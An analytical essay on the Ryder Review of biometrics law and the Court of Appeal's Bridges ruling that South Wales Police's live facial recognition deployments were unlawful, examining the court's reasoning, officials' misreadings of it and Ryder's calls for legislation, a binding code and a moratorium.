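# The Ryder Review and the Bridges v South Wales Police facial recognition ruling

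## What the Court of Appeal decided about South Wales Police

*The Ryder Review* (Ryder, 2022) is an independent study of the law in England and Wales on biometric data, which are measurements of the body or behaviour that can identify a person. It called for new legislation and gave live facial recognition as perhaps the clearest example of the need for it. The first court case in England and Wales on this technology ended in 2020, when three Court of Appeal judges held in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* that the force had used it unlawfully.

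Live facial recognition (LFR) software compares the faces of people passing a camera, in real time, with a watchlist of facial images that the police compile for each deployment. The judges called the technology automated facial recognition, and South Wales Police called its system AFR Locate. The force led the national trials of the technology with Home Office funding.

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who lives in Cardiff, brought the claim with the support of Liberty, a civil liberties organisation. He objected to the force's use of LFR in general and to its use on two particular days.

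On 21 December 2017 the force parked a van with LFR cameras on Queen Street, a busy shopping street in Cardiff, from 8am to 4pm. Its watchlists held 919 people: one suspect in a serious crime, 382 people wanted on warrants, and 536 other suspects, in effect everyone the force suspected of a crime in its area. The software produced ten possible matches, eight of them correct, and officers made two arrests. Bridges said he had been six to ten feet from the van and had seen no sign about the cameras before he came close to it.

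On 27 March 2018 Bridges joined a protest outside a defence exhibition at Cardiff's Motorpoint Arena, an event that had attracted disorder and hoax bomb calls in earlier years. The police pointed the cameras at the entrance. The system made one match, which was correct, to a woman who had a suspended sentence for a false bomb report at the previous year's exhibition. Officers told the event's commander that she was there and took no further action.

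Bridges was not on a watchlist. The force could no longer check whether its cameras had captured his image, but it accepted that they had, so that the courts could deal with the legal questions. Both sides wanted guidance before any national roll-out.

The force used LFR about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, mostly at large public events, and may have scanned 500,000 faces. Haddon-Cave and Swift (2019) pointed out in *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD*, the High Court judgment under appeal, that these were not necessarily 500,000 different people. They put the number of faces scanned at about 21,500 for one rugby international and 44,500 for a weekend event in Swansea.

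### How the system matches a face

The software finds each face in the video feed and converts its features into numbers, known as a biometric template. It compares this template with those already made from the watchlist images and gives each pair a similarity score. The user sets a threshold, and any score above it counts as a possible match. Lowering the threshold makes the software miss fewer people on the watchlist but wrongly flag more people who are not on it. According to Haddon-Cave and Swift, the usual advice is to aim for a false alarm rate of 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001%, though most systems let the user choose any threshold. South Wales Police set a limit of one false alert in 1,000. If that means one per 1,000 faces scanned, the software could have produced 21 false alerts from the rugby crowd without exceeding the limit.

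When the software finds a possible match, a police officer compares the two images before anyone is stopped. If they seem to show the same person, the officer may alert colleagues nearby, who can then approach the person. If the software finds no match, as happens with nearly everyone, it deletes the face image and the template immediately, and no officer sees them. The police keep the ordinary CCTV recording for 31 days.

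The High Court dismissed Bridges's claim on every ground in September 2019. The judges, Haddon-Cave and Swift, agreed with him that scanning a face engages the right to private life, even if the data is kept only for a moment. But they thought existing law controlled the practice well enough, that the two deployments were proportionate, and that the force had broken neither data protection law nor its equality duty. Bridges appealed on five grounds. On 11 August 2020 the Court of Appeal unanimously allowed three of them.

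### Whether there was enough law

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, and the Human Rights Act 1998 makes it binding on public authorities in the UK. The police may interfere with private life only if the interference is "in accordance with the law" and necessary in a democratic society for an aim such as preventing crime. An interference that fails the first condition breaches Article 8, however mild or useful it is.

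"Law" in this sense requires rules on how a power is used, as well as the power itself. By the time of the appeal, everyone agreed that the police had the power to use LFR. The High Court had found it largely in their common-law powers, which come from judge-made law rather than a specific Act of Parliament. Bridges complained that the rules on how they used it were inadequate. Such rules must be accessible, so that people can find and understand them. They must also be foreseeable, so that a person can work out how they might be affected, and must set real limits on official discretion. They needn't be in a statute or settle every case in advance, but they must rule out arbitrary decisions. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, a later challenge to LFR in London, Holgate and Farbey (2026) described these as decisions by "whim, caprice, malice or predilection",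 a phrase they took from an earlier case.

Both sides accepted that the more intrusive a practice is, the more exact its rules must be, so much of the argument was about which earlier practices LFR resembled. The police and the Home Secretary relied on *Catt*, a 2015 Supreme Court case about a veteran peace campaigner whose presence at protests the police had recorded on a database. The court held that general data protection law, a police code on managing information and its accompanying guidance provided a sufficient legal basis. Bridges preferred *S and Marper*, in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the UK's blanket retention of fingerprints and DNA from people without a conviction. That precedent helped him less than it might have, because the Strasbourg court decided the case on proportionality and left open whether the law was clear enough.

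The Court of Appeal put LFR somewhere between the two. It rejected the force's comparison with photographs and CCTV because LFR was new, automatically processed the data of many people of no interest to the police, and used data that the Data Protection Act 2018 classed as sensitive. The judges didn't say exactly where between the two LFR falls, or how much precision that position requires. They settled the matter by reading the documents closely.

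They were looking for answers to two questions. The "who question" was who could be put on a watchlist, and the "where question" was where the police could deploy the cameras. The High Court had found sufficient law in three layers of rules taken together, and the Court of Appeal went through each of them:

- The Data Protection Act requires a proper law enforcement purpose and, for sensitive data, strict necessity. The court counted this as an important part of the framework, but nobody had suggested that it was enough alone.
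- The Surveillance Camera Code of Practice is a Home Office code to which chief constables must have regard. It mentions facial recognition and asks operators for a clear policy on whose details they hold for matching, without specifying what the policy should contain. Guidance from the Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees the code, had the same gap.
- That left the force's own policies, and these were where the case turned.

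South Wales Police's privacy impact assessment listed four groups who could go on a watchlist: people wanted on suspicion of an offence, people wanted on warrants, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required". The court accepted that the first three were objective categories. The fourth could cover anyone of interest to the police, so in practice individual officers chose whom to include. The force had also left that category out of another of its assessments, so a careful reader of both could not have told whether it applied. Its operating procedure told officers to consider the size of the watchlist, the quality and origin of the images and the rationale for inclusion, but the judges thought none of these determined who could go on the list.

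There was even less guidance on location. Counsel for the force could point to little more than a statement that it had deployed the technology at "all event types", from music and sporting events to indoor arenas. The court observed that this described past practice without setting any rule about what the police may do. The force could have required reasonable grounds for thinking that people on the watchlist would be there, for example, but it had not. An officer of a certain rank usually made the decision, but that was not enough because the officer had no criteria to apply either.

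In the High Court, Haddon-Cave and Swift had found that the force generally chose places where it could scan the most faces. It put suspects and people wanted on warrants on its lists however minor the offence, and it didn't need a specific reason to expect them at the site. The Court of Appeal thought that a proper answer to the "who" question might often answer the "where" question too, because the police would then go where they had reason to expect the people on the list.

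Also under this ground, the judges regarded the near-instant deletion of unmatched faces as crucial, and they wanted the rules to require it, whereas the force's documents only described it. They made no allowance for this being a trial. The High Court had reasoned that policies might improve as the trial went on, but the Court of Appeal found this "a little curious", since an interference is either in accordance with the law or it isn't.

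### Proportionality

The court had already found that the interference lacked a proper basis in law, so it did not need to decide whether it was proportionate. It did so anyway because it had heard full argument, and Bridges lost on this ground. Because the result did not depend on this finding, it carries less weight. The judges were also reviewing the High Court's assessment for error, which is a narrower task than making their own.

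The parties disagreed about the last step of the usual test, whether the police had struck a fair balance between individual rights and the interests of the community. The High Court had weighed the results of the two deployments, including the arrests, against a momentary scan of Bridges's face that no officer saw. Bridges argued that this weighed the benefit to everyone against the harm to one man, and that the court should have counted the intrusion on every person whose face the cameras captured.

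The Court of Appeal answered partly by pointing out that Bridges had complained of particular deployments and their effect on him. The judges accepted that it might well be right to weigh the effect on everyone in a challenge to a general measure, such as a policy or a statute. But they held that the result here would have been the same, because the effect on each of the other passers-by was as negligible as the effect on Bridges, and a very slight impact doesn't become weightier because other people share it. They said the balance is a matter of judgement, not "a question of simple multiplication".

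That last point is in tension with the rest of the judgment. If the number of people affected makes no difference, it is hard to see why anyone should count all those affected by a general policy. When deciding how precise the law had to be, the court had also treated the large number of people scanned as a reason to require more of the police than in *Catt*.

### The impact assessment and the policy document

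Section 64 of the Data Protection Act 2018 requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The authority has to assess the risks and say how it will address them. Bridges and the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, argued that South Wales Police had barely considered the people who were not on its watchlists.

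The court thought some of this unfair. The force had acknowledged that LFR might seem intrusive, had discussed Article 8, and had said plainly that it meant to process as many faces as possible. But it wrongly assumed that its use of LFR complied with Article 8. The rules left too much discretion over who could be put on a watchlist and where LFR could be used, and the force had neither assessed the risks of that discretion nor planned for them. The judges called this failure an "inevitable consequence" of their finding on the legal framework. Bridges therefore won on this ground, but it adds little to that finding. The judges did not rule on the complaint that the DPIA ignored possible race and sex bias, because that complaint lay outside this ground of appeal.

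Bridges lost on a related point, the adequacy of the force's "appropriate policy document". Section 42 of the Act requires the police to have one before they process sensitive data without consent, and it must explain how they will comply with the data protection principles and how long they will keep the data. The High Court had doubted whether the force's version was detailed enough but had declined to decide, which the Court of Appeal thought entirely proper. Both Cardiff deployments took place before the Act came into force in May 2018, so the document mattered only for the future. The Information Commissioner considered it sufficient, if barely, and the force had since revised it in line with her new guidance.

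### The equality duty

The public sector equality duty (PSED), in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality. It governs how an authority makes decisions, so an authority can breach it without having discriminated against anyone. Bridges alleged that South Wales Police had never taken proper steps to find out whether its software was biased, although facial recognition software can misidentify women and people from ethnic minorities more often than other people. He did not allege that the software was in fact biased. The force had made only one equality assessment, in April 2017.

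The High Court had seen "an air of unreality" in this complaint. It was impressed partly by the evidence of police constable Dominic Edgell, who had reviewed the alerts from deployments between mid-2017 and June 2018.

| | Alerts | True | False | False as a share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 64 | 124 | 66% |
| Women | 102 | 18 | 84 | 82% |
| All | 290 | 82 | 208 | 72% |

Edgell classed the people in 98% of the true alerts and 98.5% of the false alerts as white north European. He concluded that he had seen no bias. As for the higher share of false alerts among women, he noted that a number of them involved two people on the watchlist who were "lambs", the supplier's term for people with faces so generic that they tend to match many others.

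These are percentages of alerts, so they cannot show whether the software was biased. Testing for bias requires knowing how often the software wrongly flags a woman out of all the women it scans, and the same for men, but nobody knew how many women or men the cameras had scanned. Suppose they had scanned 100,000 faces, half of them women's. The 84 false alerts for women would then be a rate of 0.17%, and the 124 for men would be 0.25%, so the software would have done worse with men. If only a fifth of the faces had been women's, the rates would be 0.42% for women and about 0.16% for men. The two rates would be equal if women made up about 40% of the faces. The ethnicity figures have the same gap and involve much smaller numbers, since 1.5% of 208 false alerts is about three people. Whether three is too many depends on how many people from ethnic minorities the cameras scanned.

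The Court of Appeal rejected Edgell's evidence for the same reason, though it did none of this arithmetic. He didn't know the racial or gender profile of everyone scanned. The court accepted the force's reply that nobody could know this, because the system deletes unmatched faces to protect privacy. But the judges thought this did not excuse the force, since the software might still have a built-in bias and needed testing. Edgell was also not an expert on the technical side of the software.

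The High Court had also been impressed by the rule that an officer must agree with the software before anyone intervenes. The Court of Appeal held that this check could not satisfy the PSED, which required the force to inquire into possible bias. A check made after an alert does not replace that inquiry. People also make mistakes in recognising faces, which is why judges in criminal trials have to warn juries about identification evidence.

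The force could not rely on its supplier either. Paul Roberts, who was in charge of the supplier's facial recognition products, stated that the company had trained the software on roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and on a wide range of ethnicities. He would not release the details because they were commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University who gave evidence for Bridges, replied that without those details neither he nor anyone else could tell whether the software was biased. The judges did not choose between the two accounts, but noted that the police had obtained Roberts's statement in response to the lawsuit, not through their own inquiries. The court said that commercial secrecy might be understandable, but that an authority cannot delegate its equality duty. South Wales Police had never satisfied itself, directly or through independent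 verification, that the software had no unacceptable bias.

The Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had failed to inquire properly into whether the software was biased. In its press summary, the court stressed that there was no clear evidence of actual bias. The duty requires only reasonable steps, but the judges hoped that every force planning to use LFR would do everything reasonable to check for bias.

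### The limits of the ruling

Counsel for Bridges asked the court to consider a future in which the country's CCTV cameras might be linked to LFR and the police could follow a person anywhere. He cited a dissenting judgment in which Lord Kerr had argued that the legality of a power depends on its potential reach, however sparingly officials use it. The Court of Appeal declined, choosing to examine only the interference before it and leave other uses until they arose. Tomlinson (2020), in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, a barrister's case note published within a week of the judgment, objected that new surveillance technology may intrude only slightly on any one person, while the real issue is the privacy of large groups or of the whole population. The objection is strong against the ruling on proportionality, which rests on one man's exposure on two days, but weaker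 against the ruling on the legal framework, because there the court insisted on limits to police discretion without having to find that anyone had suffered much harm.

The judges also said that the case concerned local deployment by one force, not national use. They accepted that a force's own policies can count as "law" under Article 8, provided that it publishes them. The European Court of Human Rights had already taken that view of one high-security hospital's policy on secluding patients. The judges said it was not for the court to decide whether the rules on watchlists and locations belonged in a national document or in each force's policies. They thought some consistency between forces might be prudent, and suggested that the Home Secretary could amend the Surveillance Camera Code to achieve it. They did not call for an Act of Parliament, and they declined to design the missing policies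 themselves.

Bridges at first sought damages as well as declarations. The parties later agreed that the only remedy needed was a declaration, a formal statement of the legal position. They could not agree on its wording, and the court preferred the version the police proposed. The court declared that the force's use of LFR on the two dates "and on an ongoing basis" was not in accordance with the law, that the DPIA for the continuing use was therefore deficient, and that the force had not complied with the equality duty. It did not order South Wales Police to stop using LFR, and the force did not appeal.

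## How ministers, police and campaigners understood the ruling

The review that drew on this ruling began before the Court of Appeal heard the case. In July 2019 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee called for an independent review of options for using and keeping biometric data. The government had not replied by January 2020, when the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that the Nuffield Foundation set up in 2018, commissioned a review itself. The government's answer appeared only in March 2021, as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Biometrics Commissioner and the Forensic Science Regulator* (2021). In it the government rejected a moratorium on live facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK government rejects live CCTV face biometrics moratorium*.

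The institute chose Matthew Ryder, a former deputy mayor of London and a barrister specialising in human rights, policing and surveillance. He worked with Jessica Jones, a barrister at the same chambers, Javier Ruiz, a consultant on data ethics, and Samuel Rowe, a trainee barrister. Ryder writes that the institute never tried to direct them, but it already had a view when it announced the project. Its director, Carly Kind, called reform "both necessary and urgent", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute to review governance of biometric data*.

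The review team originally planned to hold two public evidence sessions in spring 2020 and publish that October. The pandemic prevented this, so the team interviewed its witnesses between September 2020 and February 2021, and the review came out in June 2022. The delay meant witnesses could discuss the Court of Appeal's judgment of August 2020, whereas in the spring they could only have discussed the High Court's ruling in favour of the police.

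Ryder counts 24 interviewees, although the list at the back of the review has 25 names. The list includes two Home Office ministers, one witness each from the Metropolitan Police and West Midlands Police, and three from the College of Policing, which sets professional standards for the police. The regulators for biometrics, surveillance cameras, forensic science and data protection took part, as did the campaign groups Liberty and Big Brother Watch and a few researchers and lawyers. Nobody on the list came from South Wales Police or from a technology company. Ryder had meant to cover private companies as fully as public bodies, but the companies were less willing to engage, and he recommended separate research on them.

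Interviews like these are good evidence of what people in responsible positions believed the law to be. If a minister says that the police won a case they lost, that shows what the minister thought. But the team chose its witnesses for their roles and expertise, so their answers can't show how common a mistake was among ministers or police officers generally. Ryder doesn't try to estimate this, and he doesn't say how many witnesses misread the judgment or who they were. The review contains no transcripts.

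### What some witnesses thought the court had decided

The review team asked every witness about the Court of Appeal's judgment and was surprised that some, "including Government ministers", thought the court had held South Wales Police's use of LFR to be lawful. The only ministers on the witness list are Baroness Williams, who was responsible for biometrics, and Kit Malthouse, who was responsible for facial matching. The team interviewed them on 20 October 2020, ten weeks after the judgment. Ryder also had some off-the-record conversations, so he may have meant other ministers, but these two are the obvious candidates. Their department should have known the result well, since the Home Secretary had taken part in the case and sent barristers to oppose Bridges.

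Ryder traced the misunderstanding to two errors. One was that some witnesses, knowing that the police have a common-law power to use LFR, assumed that their use of it was lawful. Ryder explained that a public body can hold a power and still exercise it unlawfully. For example, the police have a power to arrest suspects, but an officer who arrests someone without reasonable grounds for suspicion acts unlawfully. With LFR, the police had the power but lacked adequate rules on how to use it.

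In the High Court, Bridges argued that the police had no power to use live facial recognition, and that even if they did, the rules on its use were inadequate. He lost both arguments. He then dropped the first and won the second on appeal. A witness who had followed only the argument about powers would think the police had won, which could explain the confusion.

Ryder himself slips in writing, in two places, that the Court of Appeal found that the police had the common-law power. The High Court found this, and both sides accepted it by the time of the appeal, so the appeal judges said it was "not an issue which we have to address". Ryder's correction still stands, because it requires only that the police had the power, whichever court established it, and that the Court of Appeal held their use of it unlawful. The slip doesn't help his case either, since it credits the police with the backing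 of a higher court than they had. It could matter in later litigation, because a point that judges merely accept doesn't bind other courts as a decided point would. A smaller slip is in a footnote that gives the High Court judgment's web address for both rulings, so a reader who follows the link to the appeal gets the judgment that the police won.

The other error was to think the use of LFR was lawful because the court had not found that South Wales Police had "broken" any law. Ryder replied that the court had found the legal framework inadequate and the impact assessments insufficient, and that these failures made the use unlawful. The premise is also false, because a breach of Article 8 is itself unlawful under the Human Rights Act, and the Court of Appeal's declarations also recorded breaches of the Data Protection Act and the Equality Act.

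His phrase about impact assessments also blurs the equality finding, which concerned the force's continuing failure to check for bias. Bridges's counsel had made clear at the appeal hearing that his focus was this failure, not the written equality assessment.

These witnesses may have meant something narrower by "broken", since the court had not convicted anyone, awarded damages or ordered the force to stop. Some may also have confused the two judgments, because the High Court had reached exactly the conclusion they described about a year earlier. Ryder doesn't raise this possibility. Anyone who told the team that the police *could* use LFR lawfully, given better policies, was right. Ryder describes the witnesses as more plainly mistaken, but he doesn't quote them, so readers can't check his summary.

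Some public evidence fits his account. In a parliamentary debate on 20 January 2022, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics Commissioner and Forensic Science Regulator Debate* (2022), Malthouse told MPs that there was "already a comprehensive legal framework" for facial recognition and that it had been "tested through the courts". He cited the police's common-law powers, the Human Rights Act, the Equality Act and data protection law, among others. He also named Bridges as an example of how people can challenge the police in court, but did not mention that the police had lost. His description of the law is close to the High Court's view that several layers of law were together enough, which the Court of Appeal had overturned seventeen months earlier.

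Malthouse may still have understood the judgment when he gave the speech. The courts had indeed tested the framework, and a minister defending it had an obvious reason not to dwell on the result. He also said that the government had been working with the police to clarify when they could use LFR and "the categories of people they can look for". That comes close to the court's "where" and "who" questions, so somebody in government seems to have understood what was missing. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner (2021) had also told the Commons committee's chair in June 2021 that the Home Office had redrafted the Surveillance Camera Code. The Commissioner expected the new version to reflect "the relevant elements" of the ruling.

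Ryder worried that some of the people who had misread the judgment would help shape any new law. A minister who believes that the courts approved the existing rules has little reason to fix the faults the courts found in them.

### Useful to the police, disappointing to Liberty

Many witnesses, including some from the police, called the judgment "useful" because it set limits within which the law on LFR could develop. The police had reason to see it that way, because the court had left their power to use LFR intact, found the two Cardiff deployments proportionate, and told the force fairly specifically what its policies lacked.

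Liberty, which had supported Bridges's claim, was disappointed that the judgment didn't go further. It told the team that the court had overlooked how scanning a crowd intrudes on groups or categories of people. The court had instead considered the effect on each individual, which it thought was limited because the system automatically deletes their images. Liberty believed that this misunderstood the nature of the intrusion, and that the mistake affected any assessment of whether LFR was necessary, proportionate or discriminatory.

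The judges heard the argument that everyone scanned should count and rejected it with their remark about "simple multiplication", so "overlooked" is too strong, even if Liberty thinks their answer was a bad one. They also considered groups when they discussed the equality duty. They traced the duty to the Stephen Lawrence Inquiry, whose 1999 report made findings of institutional racism, and explained that it requires an authority to ask whether a policy that looks neutral might burden some sections of the population more than others.

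The court's answer doesn't address a stronger version of Liberty's objection. Counsel had asked the court to add up many small intrusions, but a group can also suffer a harm that no such sum would include. If people stay away from a protest because they expect cameras at the entrance, the protest is smaller, but they aren't counted among the people affected because the cameras never scan them.

That complaint fits most naturally under Articles 10 and 11 of the Convention, which protect free expression and assembly. Bridges relied on both in his original claim but did not pursue them. On appeal, his counsel's written argument criticised the force's data protection impact assessment for leaving out these rights, but the judges held that this fell outside the ground of appeal. The court therefore never ruled on whether LFR deters people from protesting, even though Bridges had been at a protest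 on one of the two days.

Big Brother Watch shared Liberty's worry about groups and raised it when discussing the judgment. Ryder agreed that data protection and human rights law miss some of the risks that biometrics pose to groups. Paul Wiles, who was Biometrics Commissioner when the team interviewed him, feared that the Information Commissioner's Office might neglect group privacy if it became the regulator for biometrics, because it concentrates on the privacy of individuals.

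### Disagreement among the bodies writing guidance

By the time the review appeared, police forces had guidance on LFR from the Information Commissioner's Office, the Surveillance Camera Commissioner and, since March 2022, the College of Policing. Ryder understood that the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, was working on guidance about watchlists. He was concerned that some of the bodies writing this guidance had "differing views on fundamental issues", including what the Bridges judgment meant.

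Ryder doesn't say which bodies disagreed, or over what. The disagreement may have been over whether guidance was enough to make the legal framework adequate. In the interviews, Lindsey Chiswick of the Metropolitan Police thought it would be, while Tony Porter, then Surveillance Camera Commissioner, was "unimpressed" by police who believed this. Ryder's own reading of the ruling is also not entirely reliable. In the same paragraph, he describes the court as "recommending consistency at the national level", but the judges had said only that some consistency might be prudent.

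These differences matter in practice because the court accepted that published policies could settle who goes on a watchlist and where the police may use the cameras. If the people drafting a policy misread Bridges, an officer could follow the policy and still put the force in breach of Article 8.

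## From one force's failings to a call for national law

Ryder wanted Parliament to settle these disagreements. He called for an Act on biometric data, binding codes of practice under it, and a halt to live facial recognition until the new rules were in force. He drew on the Court of Appeal's judgment for all three recommendations, although the court had not asked for any of them.

He starts from the court's finding that the rules governing South Wales Police's use of LFR were inadequate. He extends this to police use in general, although the judges ruled on only one force. That inference is fair because two of the three layers of rules they examined, the Data Protection Act and the Surveillance Camera Code, apply to every force in England and Wales. Another force could have escaped the same criticism only if its own policies were better.

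The call for a statute is a policy judgment. Under the principles that both sides accepted in the Court of Appeal, rules outside statute are enough if they operate within a framework of law and there are effective means of enforcing them. In Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020), Thomas Yarrow, a barrister who had represented the Home Secretary in the appeal, called Bridges's victory "Pyrrhic" and listed six points on which the police had prevailed, including that a force's own policies could count as law. Yarrow was right about local policies, though he had an interest in making the defeat look small, and Bridges's counsel had accepted one of the six points, that more intrusive practices need more exact rules.

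Ryder's reasons for a statute come mostly from outside the Bridges ruling. Nearly all his witnesses wanted legislation, and police witnesses generally thought clear statutory rules would improve their legitimacy and their ability to operate. Chris Todd of West Midlands Police said officers had to apply, case by case, laws that predated the technology. Ryder also expected other biometric technologies to raise similar problems, so he wanted one "technologically neutral" Act to set principles and procedures for all of them.

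### The DNA database as a warning

Ryder also feared that the UK would repeat with newer biometrics the "wrong turn" it had taken with DNA. In 1998 the police unlawfully kept a DNA sample from a man acquitted of burglary, and later used it to identify him in a rape case, for which he was convicted. Parliament responded in 2001 by letting the police keep DNA and fingerprints almost indefinitely. Within a few years the UK had the world's largest DNA database, which included children, people who had never been charged, and a disproportionate number of young Black men. In Ryder's view, the UK courts failed to see how serious the interference was until the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the policy in *S and Marper* in 2008. Parliament changed the law in 2012.

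The comparison is weak as legal authority. The Court of Appeal thought *S and Marper* "far removed" from Bridges's case, because the police in *S and Marper* had kept data indefinitely, whatever the offence. In his summary of the law, Ryder quotes the Strasbourg court's demand for "clear, detailed rules" on keeping biometric data, but doesn't mention this distinction. The appeal judges' own treatment of the case is a little awkward, since they then used it as one end of the spectrum on which they placed LFR.

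The comparison works better as history. In *Catt* too, the European Court of Human Rights found a breach of Article 8, in 2019, after the Supreme Court had sided with the police. The highest UK court had therefore underestimated an intrusion in both cases. But the DNA example is an odd argument for legislation as such, because the mistake in 2001 was itself legislation. A new Act could widen police powers as easily as restrict them, so Ryder's case depends on what the Act would contain.

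### What the Act would require

Ryder's Act would cover the testing, piloting, use and evaluation of biometric technology. Before trying it on the public, an organisation would have to complete several steps:

- It would publish an equality impact assessment. The court had held that the police must inquire into bias, but publication is Ryder's addition. A document alone would not be enough, since South Wales Police had written an equality assessment and still lost.
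- It would publish a privacy impact assessment that considers groups as well as individuals. The law already requires the police to assess high risks to individuals. The group element goes beyond the ruling, because the judges had refused to give more weight to a slight intrusion when it affected many people.
- It would assess the accuracy of the particular software. This is a fair inference from the equality ruling, although the court was concerned with errors that fall unequally, not with error in general.
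- It would analyse in advance whether the use was necessary and proportionate. Existing law already requires the police to meet both standards.
- A public body would refer its plans to a national ethics board, whose advice it could reject if it published its reasons. Ryder cites *Bridges* in support of the board, but the judges had not suggested one.

He also wanted organisations to get approval from a statutory body, or at least consult one, before using a new biometric technology or an existing one in a new way. Two barristers, Robin Allen and Dee Masters, had told him that current law lets people sue after a breach but does too little to prevent one.

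The Information Commissioner had made a similar argument to the Court of Appeal, relying on *Tele2 and Watson*, a European Union case about the bulk retention of communications records. The EU court had required prior review by a court or an independent body, except in urgent cases. The appeal judges did not think the law required the same for police facial recognition, because the EU case concerned covert surveillance, specific EU legislation and mainly the question of proportionality. They also rejected a complaint that people who never learn of a scan cannot challenge it afterwards, because South Wales Police had done what it reasonably could to publicise its deployments. Yet they accepted elsewhere in the judgment that many of the people scanned were probably unaware of it, a problem that prior approval would address.

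Ryder recommended keeping the existing duties under the Human Rights Act, the Equality Act and data protection law, which he considered necessary but insufficient. This fits the ruling, since Bridges won under all three. It also mattered in practice in 2022, because a government taskforce had proposed the previous year to replace the UK's general data protection regulation with a looser framework, and a new biometrics law would not have made up for weaker general protections.

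### What a public body must learn from its supplier

The Ryder Review applies the equality ruling to any public authority that uses biometric software, so a council would have to make the same inquiries as a police force. This inference is sound because Section 149 covers public authorities generally, and earlier cases had already established that they cannot delegate the duty.

He is less definite about what they must find out. He writes that an authority must satisfy itself that the technology has no built-in bias, or that the authority can overcome any bias. He also writes that officials don't usually need the expertise to understand the software, but do need enough information about how it works in practice to see its effects on equality. "Summaries, explanation or statistics" might be enough, perhaps with some information about the data the supplier used to train it. Megan Goulding of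 Liberty hoped the duty would force companies to disclose more about that data.

A summary may not be enough, though, since the supplier in *Bridges* had provided one and the force still lost. An authority that files a supplier's summary without checking it could have the same problem. Even a balanced set of training faces is only indirect evidence of how often the finished software misidentifies the people it scans, which is what matters to them.

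The police can't easily find out from deployments whether the software is biased, because it deletes unmatched faces. Keeping them might break data protection law, and Ryder doesn't recommend it. He concludes that rigorous testing must come before deployment. The court wanted both deletion and an inquiry into bias, but didn't prescribe a method. Testing in advance is the obvious way to allow both.

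### Guidance or a binding code

Lindsey Chiswick of the Metropolitan Police thought guidance would be enough, but most of Ryder's witnesses disagreed. The judgment gives her considerable support, since the judges accepted local policies as law and suggested amending a code, not passing an Act. There is also a practical case for guidance, since the police can revise it faster than Parliament can amend an Act and, as the Supreme Court had said in *Catt*, no code can anticipate every situation. The legal scholar Asress Gikay later took a middle position in *Regulating Use by Law Enforcement Authorities of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, proposing national legal rules on watchlists without sweeping regulatory change.

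Ryder recommended codes for particular sectors or technologies, the most urgent being a binding code for live facial recognition. He overstates the judgment when he claims that the court recommended national consistency. He cites paragraph 91, which is about officers having too much discretion. The relevant passage, paragraph 118, concerns only the content of local policies.

The proposal for a binding code came from a formal opinion that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) issued in October 2019. Ryder calls that opinion "prescient". The appeal judges had also read it, and said they found it interesting but that it had not affected their decision or their reasons.

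His better argument draws on what happened when the authorities tried guidance. The Home Office amended the Surveillance Camera Code in response to *Bridges*, after a consultation that lasted less than four weeks, going by the dates in a Liberty briefing (2022). Ryder found only two references to biometric technologies in the new version, which took effect in January 2022. One repeats general requirements, such as that their use must be justified and proportionate. The other advises chief officers, among other things, to set up a process for authorising LFR and to identify the criteria for it. This leaves important choices to each force, which the judgment permits.

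Others thought the revision thin. The ICO called the passage on LFR a "small addition" and reminded the Home Office that, according to the court, the Code could deal specifically with watchlists and locations. Tony Porter, the former Surveillance Camera Commissioner, described the draft as "bare bones", according to the BBC's *New police CCTV use rules criticised as bare bones*. His successor, Sampson (2021), wrote that the Home Office had ruled out changes to the Code's structure or principles from the start. The Home Office assured users in its *Update to surveillance camera code* (2021) that the new version placed no "additional burden" on them, a strange aim for an amendment prompted by a ruling that the police had too few constraints. Parliament also had little chance to improve the text. Either House had 40 days to block it, according to the Home Office's *Amended Surveillance Camera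 Code of Practice* (2021).

The College of Policing's authorised professional practice (APP) guidance of March 2022 was more substantial, and Ryder thought it probably the most detailed available. According to the College of Policing's *Live facial recognition technology guidance published*, forces should use LFR only when less intrusive methods would not achieve the same results, and each use should be targeted, based on intelligence and limited in time. The inclusion of each image on a watchlist should be necessary and proportionate. Ryder adds that an officer of at least superintendent rank, separate from the commander on the ground, should authorise each deployment in writing.

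Basing deployments on intelligence would help answer the "where" question. Necessity and proportionality alone would not answer the "who" question, because the court had already found such general tests inadequate without clearer criteria for inclusion. Ryder doesn't examine the APP in this way. He objects that the police are allowed to depart from it, so it cannot ensure the same practice everywhere or hold forces properly to account. The APP also excludes joint work with private companies. Ryder could have tied his objection to the case law by making more of the condition that non-statutory rules need effective enforcement.

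For a stronger model he looked to Scotland, where the *Scottish Biometrics Commissioner Act 2020* provides for a code that binds the police.

| | Surveillance Camera Code, England and Wales | Code under the Scottish Act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on police | Have regard to it | Comply with it |
| Use in court | Courts may take a failure to have regard to it into account | Courts must take the code into account where relevant |
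| Enforcement | The commissioner who oversees it has no enforcement powers | The commissioner can issue a compliance notice |

The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *What we do* explains that the commissioner can report a police body to the Court of Session, Scotland's highest civil court, if it ignores a compliance notice without a reasonable excuse. Ryder describes this failure to comply as contempt of court.

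Ryder would go further than Scotland in some ways. A breach of the Scottish code is not in itself a ground for legal action, but he suggests that a public authority's breach of an English code could be a ground for judicial review. The Scottish Act binds only the police and two bodies connected with them, though ministers can add others, while Ryder wanted an LFR code to cover private users too. The Scottish system had little track record when he recommended it. Brian Plastow, the first commissioner, took office only in 2021, and the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Commissioner welcomes independent biometrics review in England and Wales* still described Scotland's framework as "developing".

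### Suspending live facial recognition

Recommendation 5 is the furthest from the judgment. In Ryder's summary, it would suspend the use of LFR "in public" until the statute and the binding code are in place. The heading of the full recommendation has "in any circumstance" instead, and the text calls for a complete moratorium on use by public and private bodies. Read literally, the broader wording would stop a force from testing its software for bias on volunteers, which is one of the few ways to get the evidence the court wanted.

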